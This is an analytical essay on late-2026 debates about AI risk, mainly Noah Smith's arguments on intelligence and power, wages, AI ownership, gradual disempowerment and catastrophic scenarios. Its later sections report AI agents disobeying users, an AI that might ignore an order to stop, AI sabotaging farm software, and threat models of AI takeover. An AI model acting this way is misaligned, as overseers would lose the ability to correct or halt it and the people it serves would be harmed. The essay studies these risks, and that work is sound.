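### The physicists are not running the world

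The larger problem with the analogy is that it doesn't involve a difference in intelligence. Europeans and Native Americans belonged to the same species, and Smith says that individual ability wasn't the point. The conquest shows that a stronger system can dominate a weaker one even if the people in both are equally clever, but it provides no evidence that a cleverer type of being takes control because it is cleverer. Smith's emphasis on systems makes his history more accurate but weakens the inference that the smartest beings will be in charge.

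Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, attacked that step in May. Someone had asked him to define intelligence, and he called it the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, which is nearly Legg and Hutter's definition. The other person then asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel had unknowingly defined intelligence as power, and he realised that by this standard Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

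Patel argues that if intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. "The physicists are not running the world", he writes. Games such as Go and Diplomacy encourage a mistaken picture of how people gain power, because their designers removed almost everything except strategic reasoning. Outside games, a president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government's authority and obey it. Patel doesn't deny that an AI could seek power, but he doubts that training models to be very good at coding and similar work also makes them good at gaining it.

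This is a good correction, but the example of the physicists is weaker evidence than it seems. If the cleverest 1% of people were each ten times as likely as anyone else to become head of government, they would still supply only about 9% of heads of government, because everyone else is so numerous. Intelligence could therefore help a great deal even if most leaders are not among the cleverest people. People also differ from one another much less than they differ from chimpanzees, so a weak relationship between intelligence and power among humans may not hold for a mind far outside the human range.

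Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but a Britain with many people like him built a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ has only a modest relationship to a person's income but a strong one to a country's success. The data on national IQ are patchy and many researchers distrust them, but the steam engine example illustrates the point without them. Patel concludes that automated firms will beat everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", without any single AI outthinking humanity. He doesn't dispute Smith's first claim, but he rejects a direct step from it to the second and describes a slower process instead.

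Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing AI. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He set out these arguments in September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), in which he declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate, and he kept to them in a long November essay. Robbins summarizes this position as "a mechanism, not an elixir", and deducts half a point because Pinker took fifty pages to explain it.

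The conquest is a decent example of his point about knowledge. Lewis and Clark had better instruments than anyone they met, but they didn't understand the politics of the country they were crossing, and their instruments were no help with that. An AI would also have to learn how a particular ministry or board of directors works before it could get its way there. This real obstacle may not last, because people are already giving AI their emails and meeting minutes.

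Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only common sense. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of the human level. He points out that Pinker has expected AI to stall since 2019 and in 2023 doubted that it would "improve exponentially", forecasts that have not held up well. Alexander adds that AI's abilities rise together, so that the models best at translation are also best at sonnets and forecasting. Some of this is weak evidence for a single underlying quantity, because any two things that improve over time will correlate, as phone cameras and phone batteries did after 2010.

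That reply addresses whether AI will become smarter than people, but not whether it would then be in control. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) also has a gap. It begins with a scenario in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and Pinker is most concerned to show that extinction is far-fetched, but Smith's second claim doesn't require anyone to die. An AI with no will to power and many blind spots could still end up making most of the decisions if people found it convenient to let it.

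### AI as an organisation

The best way to repair Smith's argument is to suppose that AI could supply organisation as well as intelligence. A commenter on Patel's post explains how. Among humans, the person who understands physics is rarely the one who can direct a crowd, so any large project has to bring different people together, and power goes to whoever can direct them. One AI might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. It could also run as thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals.

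Large human organisations spend much of their effort keeping people in agreement. Ten people make 45 pairs who might misunderstand each other, and a thousand people make 499,500. Companies and governments use managers, rules and meetings to manage this, but they still often fail. Copies of an AI that start with the same knowledge and aims would avoid many of these misunderstandings. On this account, a higher intelligence would also be better organised, and the gap between AI and people could come to resemble the one Smith describes between Europeans and Native Americans.

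By late 2026, AI had some of the advantages on Smith's list. It could write, keep records and do much of a bureaucracy's work. It had nothing like shipbuilding or metallurgy of its own, because people ran the chip factories and the power stations. The commenter, like Smith, expects AI to gain direct control of the physical world eventually.

Copies of an AI also do not necessarily form one side. If two rival banks use the same model, each bank's copies work for that bank. Smith notes that Naam also argues that large teams of agents are less effective than many people believe. The repair works only if the copies share goals that matter more to them than their separate instructions, or if the people giving the instructions gradually stop doing so.

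The second possibility requires much less of the AI and gets around Patel's point about authority. An AI wouldn't have to persuade millions of strangers to trust it if the owners of a company put it in charge. The company would already have contracts, property, the protection of the courts, and staff who are used to following instructions. The English colony of Massachusetts Bay also began as a company. In 1630 its leaders took the royal charter across the Atlantic, which made it much harder for anyone in London to control them.

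## Ownership, wages and losing control without violence

People who expect AI to do most of the work tend to hope that other people will still pay for care, art and cooking by humans, or that the government will give everyone a decent income. According to Huxiu, Smith argues in his February essay that both hopes depend on humans having something to pay with. A carer can't make a living from clients who own nothing, and a welfare state needs a source of money. For now humans own all the property in the world, but Smith thinks that something as clever as AI would almost certainly find a way to change that, after which people would keep only what AI allowed them.

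Smith sounded much more optimistic two years earlier, when his *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) argued that most people could have well-paid work even if AI became better than them at every task. The article is compatible with the essay because it assumed that humans own AI and receive all its profits. Smith did worry in the article that AI might "successfully demand ownership of its own means of production", and the essay in effect treats that as the likely outcome. But good wages would be uncertain even if AI never owned anything.

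### Work for the slower worker

The 2024 article relies on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would, even if another producer makes everything faster. In a textbook example Smith borrows, an investor types faster than his secretary but still pays the secretary to type, because he can't make deals during the hours he spends typing.

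Numbers make it clearer what the theory promises. Suppose an AI and a person can both do two tasks, A and B:

| | Hours for one A | Hours for one B | As given up to make one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Person | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |

The AI is faster at making both A and B, but the person should make the Bs. The AI needs 20 hours to make ten Bs, and in that time it could make 20 As. The person needs 100 hours to make ten Bs, and in that time could make only one A. If the person makes the ten Bs instead of the AI, the two together therefore produce 19 more As.

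Nobody will give the person more than 2 As for a B, because the AI can make a B by giving up only 2 As. So the person can get at most 20 As for 100 hours of work.

Now the AI improves and needs only 0.2 hours for a B. It gives up 0.2 of an A each time, which is still more than the person's 0.1, so the person should still do B. But nobody will now pay more than 0.2 of an A for a B, so the person can earn at most 2 As in 100 hours. That is a tenth of the previous maximum, although they work as hard and as well as before. If food and rent for that period cost 5 As, their wages can no longer cover them.

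If the AI can do B in 0.05 hours, it gives up less by doing B than the person does, and the person should switch to A. Smith worried about such switches in 2024, because if AI took over medicine for ten years and the work then returned to humans, the medical schools would have declined.

*Why I'm worried about job loss* objects that comparative advantage does not predict wages, the number of jobs or who gets the proceeds. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one. Both are right about the theory, and Smith mostly agrees. When he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he complained that readers had taken "possible" to mean "certain".

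The effect on wages also depends on which tasks AI improves at. If the AI in the example became ten times faster at both tasks, it would still give up 2 As for every B, and the most the person could earn in As wouldn't change. Wages fall when AI catches up at the particular tasks people do for a living. Unfortunately, as Smith describes them, AI engineers and their investors start by asking what people would pay to have done, and most of that work is already somebody's job.

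### Does compute stay scarce?

Smith's case for high wages depends on a shortage of compute, which AI needs and human brains don't. The shortage limits how much work AI can take over. In his example, an AI doctor provides a $1,000 appointment, while a human doctor provides one worth only $200. But the AI could use the same compute to do $2,000 of electrical engineering. Using the AI as an engineer and leaving the patient to the human therefore produces more value, $2,200 in total.

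This works as long as there is $2,000 engineering work left to do. If there were enough compute for all of it, and the next best use were worth $300, the AI should see the patient too.

Smith replies that the uses for AI won't run out. More AI makes society richer, richer people want more things, and their spending pushes the value of AI's time back up. He writes that no amount of abundance can make comparative advantage irrelevant. That is true, but a person can have a comparative advantage and still earn a terrible wage. No employer has to pay a worker more than the price of the compute that could do the same job. That price falls as companies build more chips and find ways to do the job with fewer of them, and it rises as people find new uses for AI. Smith is betting that the new uses will have the larger effect, and theory alone can't settle whether he is right.

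As evidence that compute will stay scarce, Smith cites Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, or rises about 19% a year. If AI made the economy grow by 20% a year, a rate he mentions, the world could afford about as many new factories as before, each making better chips. At 10% growth, it would have to build fewer.

In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, a March 2024 email exchange, the blogger Steve Newman asked what would stop the world from building more factories, of an older design if necessary. Smith answered, "Yep." Newman also asked why an owner who cared only about output would feed inefficient workers when the same land, materials and electricity could go into making chips. Smith compared this to the textbook case in which one person is born owning everything and everyone else starves. He thought the long-run answer depended on technology.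 Newman expected no serious natural limit, so wages would depend on limits that governments impose.

In an update to the article, Smith pointed readers to a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In one version, wages rise while a few tasks still need people, because those tasks are a bottleneck and the people who can do them become more valuable. Once machines can do the last of these tasks, human work abruptly goes from being a necessary complement to AI to being a poor substitute for it, and wages collapse, though not to zero. If this is right, good wages today are little assurance of good wages later.

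### Bidding for land and electricity

People also have to buy food, heating and housing, and AI uses some of the same resources. Smith himself uses horses as a warning. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, and their feed was getting cheaper, but cars made their stables and their keepers' time too valuable to use on them, so there are far fewer horses now.

A household that uses 30 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day at 15 cents each pays $4.50. If a data centre could earn $2 from every kilowatt-hour, it could pay almost that much, and if supply couldn't grow to meet the demand, the household's bill would approach $60 a day. The AI's owner would only have to outbid the household, and the AI wouldn't need to own the power station or want to harm anyone. Smith says something similar happened in India in the late 1800s, when cash crops for distant buyers are thought to have worsened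 a famine that killed millions.

By 2026 this had become his main economic worry. In his introduction to the republished article, he wrote that the danger from AI is really that "it'll gobble up all the land and energy", not that it will take all the jobs. He favoured some legal limit on data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted. In his emails to Newman he had suggested nationalising natural resources and paying the proceeds to everyone, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does with part of the state's oil money. He thought this would be easier than collective ownership of AI and would have the same result in the long run.

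The fund is a clever answer because its payments rise if demand from AI pushes up the price of electricity. But people would then live on a government cheque instead of wages, so a lot would depend on whether the government kept sending it.

### Could an AI own property?

An AI could hold property in its own name only if the law treated it as a person, as it treats companies. The US states of Idaho and Utah passed laws denying AI legal personhood in 2022 and 2024, respectively. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and explicitly bar AI from owning property or running a company. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", mainly to settle who pays for the damage they cause, but the Commission didn't take up the idea.

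Company law may offer a way round such bans. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued that under some American statutes a person could set up a company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. The program would then control a legal person, though it would not be a legal person itself. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this.

In *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, Smith said it would be a mistake to let AIs own assets before they act as though they want them. Once they do want them, he thought, people might have to agree, because refusing could lead to a war that people would lose. Fradkin suggested that ownership might give AIs a reason to want the human economy to do well, just as companies pay staff in shares so that they want the company to do well. Smith said that depended on whether AIs wanted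 money, and proposed giving them non-voting shares.

Benzell raised the problem that AIs don't die. A patient investor who never spends anything could in theory end up owning everything. If AIs owned 0.1% of the world's wealth and earned 7% a year on it, while everyone else's wealth grew by 3%, they would own half of the world's wealth after about 180 years. Benzell's half-serious remedy was to make each AI give up its life after 50 years. By then, the AIs' share would be only about 0.7%. The rule would fail if AIs could leave their money to other AIs.

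On these figures, AI would gain power slowly through compound interest, and people would have plenty of time to notice. It would gain power faster by making decisions about property that humans still legally own. If a company's managers put AI in charge, its shareholders may notice only a higher dividend. Smith's argument seems stronger in this form, since it requires no change in the law.

### When institutions stop needing people

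Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose control this way without any AI seizing power or even wanting it. They argue that the economy, governments and culture serve human beings partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other reason, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true, is that these institutions can't work without people. A café sells coffee to its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needed their work.

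Governments depend on people. They need taxpayers, so they have a reason to educate children and keep adults healthy. They need officials to carry out their decisions, and soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even dictators have to keep some of these people on their side.

AI could remove each of these needs. If taxes on wages supply 60% of a government's revenue, a general strike is a financial emergency. If they supply 3% and AI companies supply most of the rest, the government can outlast the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Unlike an oil state, a state with automated surveillance and weapons might not need human soldiers either.

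The argument about culture is more speculative. An idea that ruins the people who believe it usually dies out with them or loses to its rivals, which has limited how much harm ideas can do. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas among themselves, that limit weakens. The paper's early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm and spread mostly through people, so it is weak evidence that AI systems could sustain a culture without them.

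In the paper's account, as in Smith's, competition among firms and governments drives the change. Employers also stop training people for work they expect AI to do soon, so fewer people can do it and AI becomes harder to avoid. (The experiment in which junior programmers learned less when they used AI suggests one way this could begin.)

An obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI and pay everyone an income, so that people can live without jobs. But citizens could lose some of the leverage they once had as taxpayers, and the state could gain leverage over them because they would depend on its payments. This is a weakness in Smith's plan for a resource fund, although a fund with strong legal protection would be harder to interfere with than an annual budget.

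Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people can be better off than ever. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60. If output rises to 1,000 and workers' share falls to 12%, they receive 120, twice as much as before, but only about an eighth of the economy now depends on them. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities, which Kulveit and colleagues argue could end in human extinction. Smith's second claim requires only relative disempowerment.

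### What might outlast usefulness

People can keep rights after they stop being economically useful. Pensioners can't strike and mostly pay less tax than workers, yet politicians are usually afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Norway has had large oil revenues for half a century and is still among the world's most democratic countries. It had elections, courts and a free press before it found the oil, and a rich democracy that adopts AI would start from a similar position.

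These examples are encouraging, but both still depend on people working. Workers protect pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Norway's oil money still pays human police officers, teachers and judges. If nobody worked, everyone would be in the pensioners' position, with no workers to take their side. The institutions might hold anyway, but they have never been tested that far.

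In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks the paper portrays people as far too passive. In its feedback loops, each loss of influence leads to another with little resistance. He points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811–12, and to the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. This time, many of those who stand to lose their work are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. The European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, so he also expects countries to take different paths, which would make the paper's "global and permanent" outcome less likely.

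He is right that a forecast that ignores resistance is incomplete. But as he acknowledges, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. His examples from organised labour were more successful, such as the American screenwriters who struck in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. They had leverage because the studios still needed them to write scripts. Such resistance works best before AI can replace the people resisting, so its success so far is weak evidence of what would happen later.

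*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* rejects the view that humanity will become a class of landlords and shareholders living on the work of machines. This view has some support, since some people already live on dividends without doing anything useful and keep their shares. But in the United States the richest tenth of households own most of the shares, so many people would have little to live on. Shares are also valuable only because courts and police enforce their owners' claims. If AI eventually did much of the enforcing, owners would depend on it to uphold their rights, even against AI itself.

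Legal rights would probably delay people's loss of control for a long time, and they are much easier to defend while people are still needed. Kulveit and colleagues have a good case that institutions that no longer need people would lose one of their main reasons for serving them. They go too far if they mean that institutions will stop serving people as soon as that happens.

### Pay and work in 2026

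Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That year was on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income. Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

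The 50% mark has no special economic meaning for workers' share of income. An extra $1 of profit for every $100 of income is enough to take that share from 50% to 49.5%, even if nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut. Large profits at companies that sell AI chips could therefore lower the share without AI replacing anyone. The figure also leaves out what self-employed people earn.

Most of the decline happened too early for today's AI to have caused it. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, uses a different measure, which covers businesses outside farming. On that measure, workers' share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. So at least two thirds of the fall since 1960 came before anyone could use a modern language model.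 Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, names automation, globalisation and weaker unions as causes, and the automation includes decades of ordinary machines and software.

The latest drop is harder to explain away, because it coincides with the spread of AI agents. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, gives these changes from a year earlier for businesses outside farming:

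| Third quarter of 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|
| Output | +2.6% |
| Hours worked | +0.2% |
| Output per hour | +2.4% |
| Hourly pay after inflation | +0.7% |

The bureau had first estimated the rise in output per hour, or productivity, at 2.1%. In the third quarter, productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures are noisy, however, and productivity growth has averaged 2.3% a year since late 2019, close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

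Mass replacement of workers would cause a large fall in hours worked, and hours hardly changed. But total hours can stay steady while one group loses work. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, but that AI already seemed to be replacing some younger, less experienced workers. Reuters reported in *Fed's Barr* (2026) that he thought much would depend on whether competition made AI cheap for everyone or a few companies kept most of the gains.

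The table's figures on pay are more worrying. Workers' output per hour grew more than three times as fast as their hourly pay after inflation. That fits relative disempowerment, in which people get richer while their share shrinks, but it also fits a long decline in workers' bargaining power that began well before AI. It doesn't fit the sudden wage collapse in the Korinek–Suh model, though in that model wages keep rising until only a few tasks are left for people.

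## Smith's follow-up on catastrophic risk

*Updated thoughts on AI risk* is mainly about the risk of AI killing people, which Smith treats separately from people losing their wages and their say in what happens. His bad mood over the sick rabbit, which later recovered, explains only the essay's gloomy tone. Since 2023 he had also become much more worried about AI that would kill people instead of leaving them "comfortably impotent".

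### Three posts about three kinds of AI

Smith seems to have changed his mind twice, but his posts are mostly about different machines:

| When | Which AI he meant | What he concluded |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The chatbots of the time | They can't destroy humanity, because they only talk |
| December 2025 | An AI far cleverer than people | It would probably live peacefully alongside them |
| February 2026 | Agents that write and run code | They could cause a catastrophe, above all in the wrong hands |

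Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023) lists ways humanity could die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, biological weapons, mass suicide and extermination by robots. Smith couldn't see how a language model would bring about any of them, since it only produced text, and only when asked. He thought people who talked to a fluent model assumed it had the rest of a human mind too. A model might tell a terrorist how to make a weapon, he argued, but so might a search engine. If a rogue model tried to talk people into destroying themselves, it would probably give less disastrous bad advice first, which would put everyone on guard.

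Readers who commented on Noahpinion (2023) objected that people feared what rapid progress in AI was leading to, and that hardly anyone feared the chatbots of the day. The objection was fair, and Smith had partly conceded it by writing that a more general AI might kill everyone.

Smith argued in 2023 that a language model could tell a person what to do but had no way to tell a robot. In 2026 he said that he would still have been right if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs" (large language models), since a chatbot is only one way to use such a model. He had missed that code is also a language. A model that can write code can give instructions to machines, and an agent can run them without waiting for a person. Because robots run on software, the distinction between instructing people and instructing robots stopped mattering once models could write code.

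Smith was calm about superintelligence in his December 2025 post, but he promised to end the post with what did scare him about AI, so even then he wasn't saying that AI was safe.

### Disease, hunger and robots

Smith's greatest fear is an engineered disease. He imagines someone who wants to kill everyone and has an AI without safeguards to do expert work that the person could never have done alone. He ranks this first because it requires the least. Building a robot army or cutting off the world's food would be hard, but a disease spreads by itself, and Covid showed how vulnerable people are. He also doubts that laboratories everywhere will keep humans involved if full automation is faster.

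As evidence of AI's growing skill, Smith cites a test of practical laboratory problem-solving. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, while OpenAI's 2025 model o3 scored 43.8%. Answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it, though. According to the response he got from GPT-5.2, AI didn't yet replace experiments, and extinction by this route was less likely than the collapse of civilisation.

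A calculation with invented numbers shows why expert help could matter. Suppose one person in a million has the skill to cause such a catastrophe, one in a million would want to, and the two are unrelated. Among eight billion people, the expected number with both the skill and the desire is 0.008, so there is probably nobody. If AI gave one person in ten the skill, the expected number would be 800. Those people would still need materials and equipment, which is one reason safeguards on AI aren't the only ones that matter.

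Many biologists are less worried. Belshaw, in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, quotes a reply to Smith from Claus Wilke, who designs biological systems by computer and develops AI to do so. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* gives a reason that has little to do with AI. Attackers rarely use biological weapons, partly because they are hard to make and partly because nobody can aim or time them. People who want to cause harm usually choose the tool that best serves their purpose. This is a good argument about armies and most terrorists, but it doesn't apply to the person in Smith's scenario, who doesn't want to spare anyone.

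Smith has become more worried since February. By 4 December, *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026) was calling this the most pressing issue facing humanity. Smith and Naam reply to the biologists that experts keep underestimating AI. In one survey, the median expert expected AI to match a top team of virologists on troubleshooting tests in 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) expected it in 2034. AI had done so by April 2025. That is a reason to distrust confident reassurance, but it doesn't show that someone who passes the test could cause a catastrophe.

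Smith's next scenario is starvation. Almost every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in rich countries depends on software, and he expects AI to write all of it before long. If an AI sabotaged that software, he thinks people would begin to starve within weeks. E. M. Forster told a similar story in "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live in separate rooms and depend on a machine until it breaks down. Smith cites the trial in which programmers learned less when they used AI, and suspects that in ten years too few people will be able to repair the code by hand.

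An estimate of "weeks" would be too short if only the tractors failed, because farmers harvest most grain once or twice a year and people eat stored grain in between. Failures in mills, cold storage and deliveries would be more urgent. Smith ranks this scenario below disease because he thinks a rival company's AI could probably repair the damage, unless the saboteur locked everyone out. If most farm software came from the same few models, a shared weakness could cause trouble even if the AIs didn't collude.

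For now, Smith worries least about a robot takeover. To do without people, an AI would have to control everything needed to reproduce itself, from mines to chip and robot factories. Robots were still crude in 2026 and AI had no long-term memory, so Smith thinks there is time to prepare. He also expects any AI that could run that whole supply chain to be smart enough to prefer peace.

He doesn't seem to have a firm order for the last two. In March he said only a disease or an army of robots could kill humanity, with robots a distant second, and he didn't count starvation.

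### Chatbot, genie, god

Smith gave that second ranking to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, in the episode *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. He also described three stages of AI: a chatbot, which talks; a genie, which does what its owner orders, however difficult the task; and a god, which has its own aims. He thought that "a genie is more dangerous than a god," and had come to expect that AI would be highly intelligent and able to work unsupervised for long periods well before it had a will or stable goals.

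His reason is that some people are murderous. He had assumed that as AI became more capable, it would also start to stray from its tasks or refuse them, which would limit what an owner could do with it and warn everyone else. The coding agents of early 2026 changed his mind because they worked for long periods on whatever people told them to do. He concluded that AI could become enormously more powerful and remain "a dutiful slave". Its work might still be sloppy, but he argued that causing a catastrophe takes less reliability than driving a car.

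Before Smith, Bostrom used "genie" for an AI that carries out commands, and what he called a "sovereign" resembles Smith's god. A passage from Bostrom in *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* warns that a genie might satisfy a command in a disastrous way its owner never intended, such as covering the planet with paperclips. Smith ranks a misunderstood order as only the second most likely route to disaster, behind one in which the AI understands the order perfectly well.

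Reports of AI agents disobeying their users make Smith less worried, partly because a disobedient AI might refuse to help a murderer. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov similarly declined to report an apparent American missile attack, which was a false alarm. Disobedience also alerts companies and governments to the danger while the damage is still small. Smith points out that the American authorities started watching fertiliser sales closely only after the Oklahoma City bombing. He expects AI, like nuclear weapons and industrial pollution, to be most dangerous before people learn to limit it.

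An AI that ignores a murderer's orders is only partly reassuring, because it might also ignore an order to stop. The first disaster would be a useful warning only if it were small, and Smith mainly fears a large one.

This fear is almost the reverse of the one in his essay, where people lose power because AI makes the decisions. In the genie stage, AI gives individual people more power than anyone can safely have. Measures against one danger could worsen the other. If governments let AI monitor everyone to catch the rare murderer, they would give up some of the control that he says in the essay people will lose.

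### Where the 10% came from

People who debate the dangers of AI use "p(doom)" to mean the probability they put on disaster. In his previous conversation with Shapira, Smith had put the probability of human extinction at 0.1%. In March he said he might have put the collapse of civilisation at about 1% at that time. His estimate of the risk from a godlike AI was still much the same, but he now put the risk from the genie at 10%.

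The 10% figure covers extinction and the collapse of civilisation, but not disempowerment, which Smith had called inevitable. He expected some people to survive, but didn't know whether they could rebuild. Shapira suggested 5% for a disaster from which humanity never recovers, and Smith replied that he didn't know enough to give a useful number.

Smith reached his view of the risk partly by arguing with chatbots. The best models' estimates started at about 1.5%, and he kept raising further dangers until he had "badgered" them up to 10%, where they stopped. That increase multiplies the odds by about seven, which would be justified only if his points, taken together, were about seven times as likely to hold in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Some of his points may have been good, but he was trying to raise the estimates, and someone who spent as long listing reasons for calm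 might have got a lower number. The models' agreement therefore adds very little to his own opinion.

He also looked at a 2023 survey of forecasters, whose answers clustered around 0% and 10%. From this he concluded that people had "better act as if the ten percenters are right". That may be sensible caution, but it isn't an estimate, because the average for a group split evenly between 0% and 10% is 5%.

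Smith didn't give a date for the figure either, though he discussed how AI would develop over the next 20 years or so. A 10% risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.5% a year.

In the most confusing part of the interview, Shapira asked what number Smith would have given a year earlier if he had been thinking about the question. Smith said "probably about ten percent". This surprised Shapira, who had announced a big change of mind. Smith explained that he would have reached the same conclusion a year earlier if he had known what he now knew about agents. Later he agreed that his figure had risen tenfold. The two answers are compatible if the first is what he would have said with his new information and the second compares that figure with what he had believed. A tenfold rise matches his move from about 1% to 10% for collapse. Measured from his old 0.1%, the rise would be hundredfold, but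 that number was for extinction alone.

By August, Smith (2026), in *Here's how we're all going to die*, was giving AI-enabled bioterrorism alone the same 10% chance of ending civilisation, and a 30% chance of "world-changing" destruction, "off the top of my head". A few weeks later, Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quoted Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing every human within a decade at more than 10%. The percentages are similar, but Hubinger's is for a far worse outcome. He was worried that nobody yet had a plan for keeping a superintelligence's aims compatible with human ones.

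### Are smarter beings more peaceful?

Smith is calm about a godlike AI partly because of an argument in the December post, which Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) quotes. Economists usually assume local nonsatiation, which means that a person would always prefer some slightly different bundle of goods. Smith argues that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could instead make itself content with what it has and become a "harmless stoner".

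Let x be the resources an AI has, b the amount it wants, and its satisfaction

U = −(x − b)²

Satisfaction is highest, at zero, when x equals b. If the AI has 10 units and wants 1,000, it has a reason to take 990 from somebody else. If it changes b to 10, it is already as satisfied as it can be.

But it has to choose that change while it still wants 1,000. By its present standard, getting 1,000 units scores 0 and settling for 10 scores −980,100. It would refuse to change unless it mainly wanted to feel satisfied, as some people who take drugs do. Smith and Shapira disagreed about whether an AI that nobody had programmed to be good would make itself harmless. Smith suggested deliberately giving fairly clever AIs the ability to change their own goals, but companies would have little use for a worker that could lose interest in its work.

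He also points out that people in rich societies buy more services while their consumption of goods has levelled off. That is reassuring only if AI's consumption levels off low enough, because an AI that levelled off at using half of the world's electricity would be a catastrophe for everyone else.

To reduce competition for resources, Smith proposes moving AI into space, which suits computers better than people. Most of the Sun's light is available there, since Earth receives only about one two-billionth of it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence might want that small share too. He argues that the gains from trade don't protect Earth's inhabitants, because the AI could probably make more with their sunlight than they could. Europeans could likewise have traded with Native Americans, but often preferred to take their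 land.

In February Smith added that cleverer people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. Even if that is true, intelligence may not be the cause. Rich countries have courts, trade and a lot to lose in a war, and clever people have the same capacity for sympathy as everyone else. Rich societies have also treated their equals better than the weak, and humans would be weak compared with a far more powerful AI. European countries were among the richest in the world when they conquered much of it, and people in rich countries generally eat more meat than people in poor ones.

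The standard objection is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. A chess program, for example, searches many moves ahead and picks the line that scores best. If a programmer reverses the scores for winning and losing, the program will search just as far ahead for a way to lose. Bostrom made the general argument in a 2012 paper, *The superintelligent will*. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, cite it as an example of treating AI like a separate species.

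The thesis shows that a brilliant and murderous AI is possible, not that one is likely. People train AI on human writing and reward it for being helpful, so its goals won't be random. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that even an AI with the wrong goals would be more likely to cooperate with people or avoid them than to wipe them out. But that argument draws on how groups with power over each other behave, so it is strongest while people can still hurt the AI. *Varieties of doom* suggests that human intelligence grew through cooperation in groups, but warns that this doesn't guarantee kindness in AI any more than it does in people.

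Smith's genie also weakens the case for a simple link between intelligence and peace, because it becomes far more capable and still carries out a murderer's orders. If a god would behave differently, it must be because it chooses its own aims, and the behaviour of clever people and rich countries is poor evidence of what a machine would choose. Smith can still rank robots last for the next few years, because they are crude and AI depends on people. His 0.1% for a god is much harder to defend, since by then robots would no longer be crude and AI would no longer depend on people.

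## Who can stop or redirect AI in late 2026

Smith wrote in February that humanity's destiny was "(mostly) out of our hands". By December, regulators and courts had made several decisions about AI companies, and the companies had disclosed some unwanted AI behaviour. Whether these events support his claim depends on what "out of our hands" means.

### Can't, won't, or only in part

"Out of our hands" could mean any of these:

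- People can't stop AI even if they try, because it can get round whatever they do.
- People could stop AI but won't, because a company or country that held back would lose ground to its rivals.
- People can steer parts of AI, such as where it drives or which army uses it, but nobody can steer the whole.

A failed attempt to switch off an AI would be evidence that people can't stop it, but if they had a working off switch and were all afraid to use it, that would be evidence that they are unwilling to.

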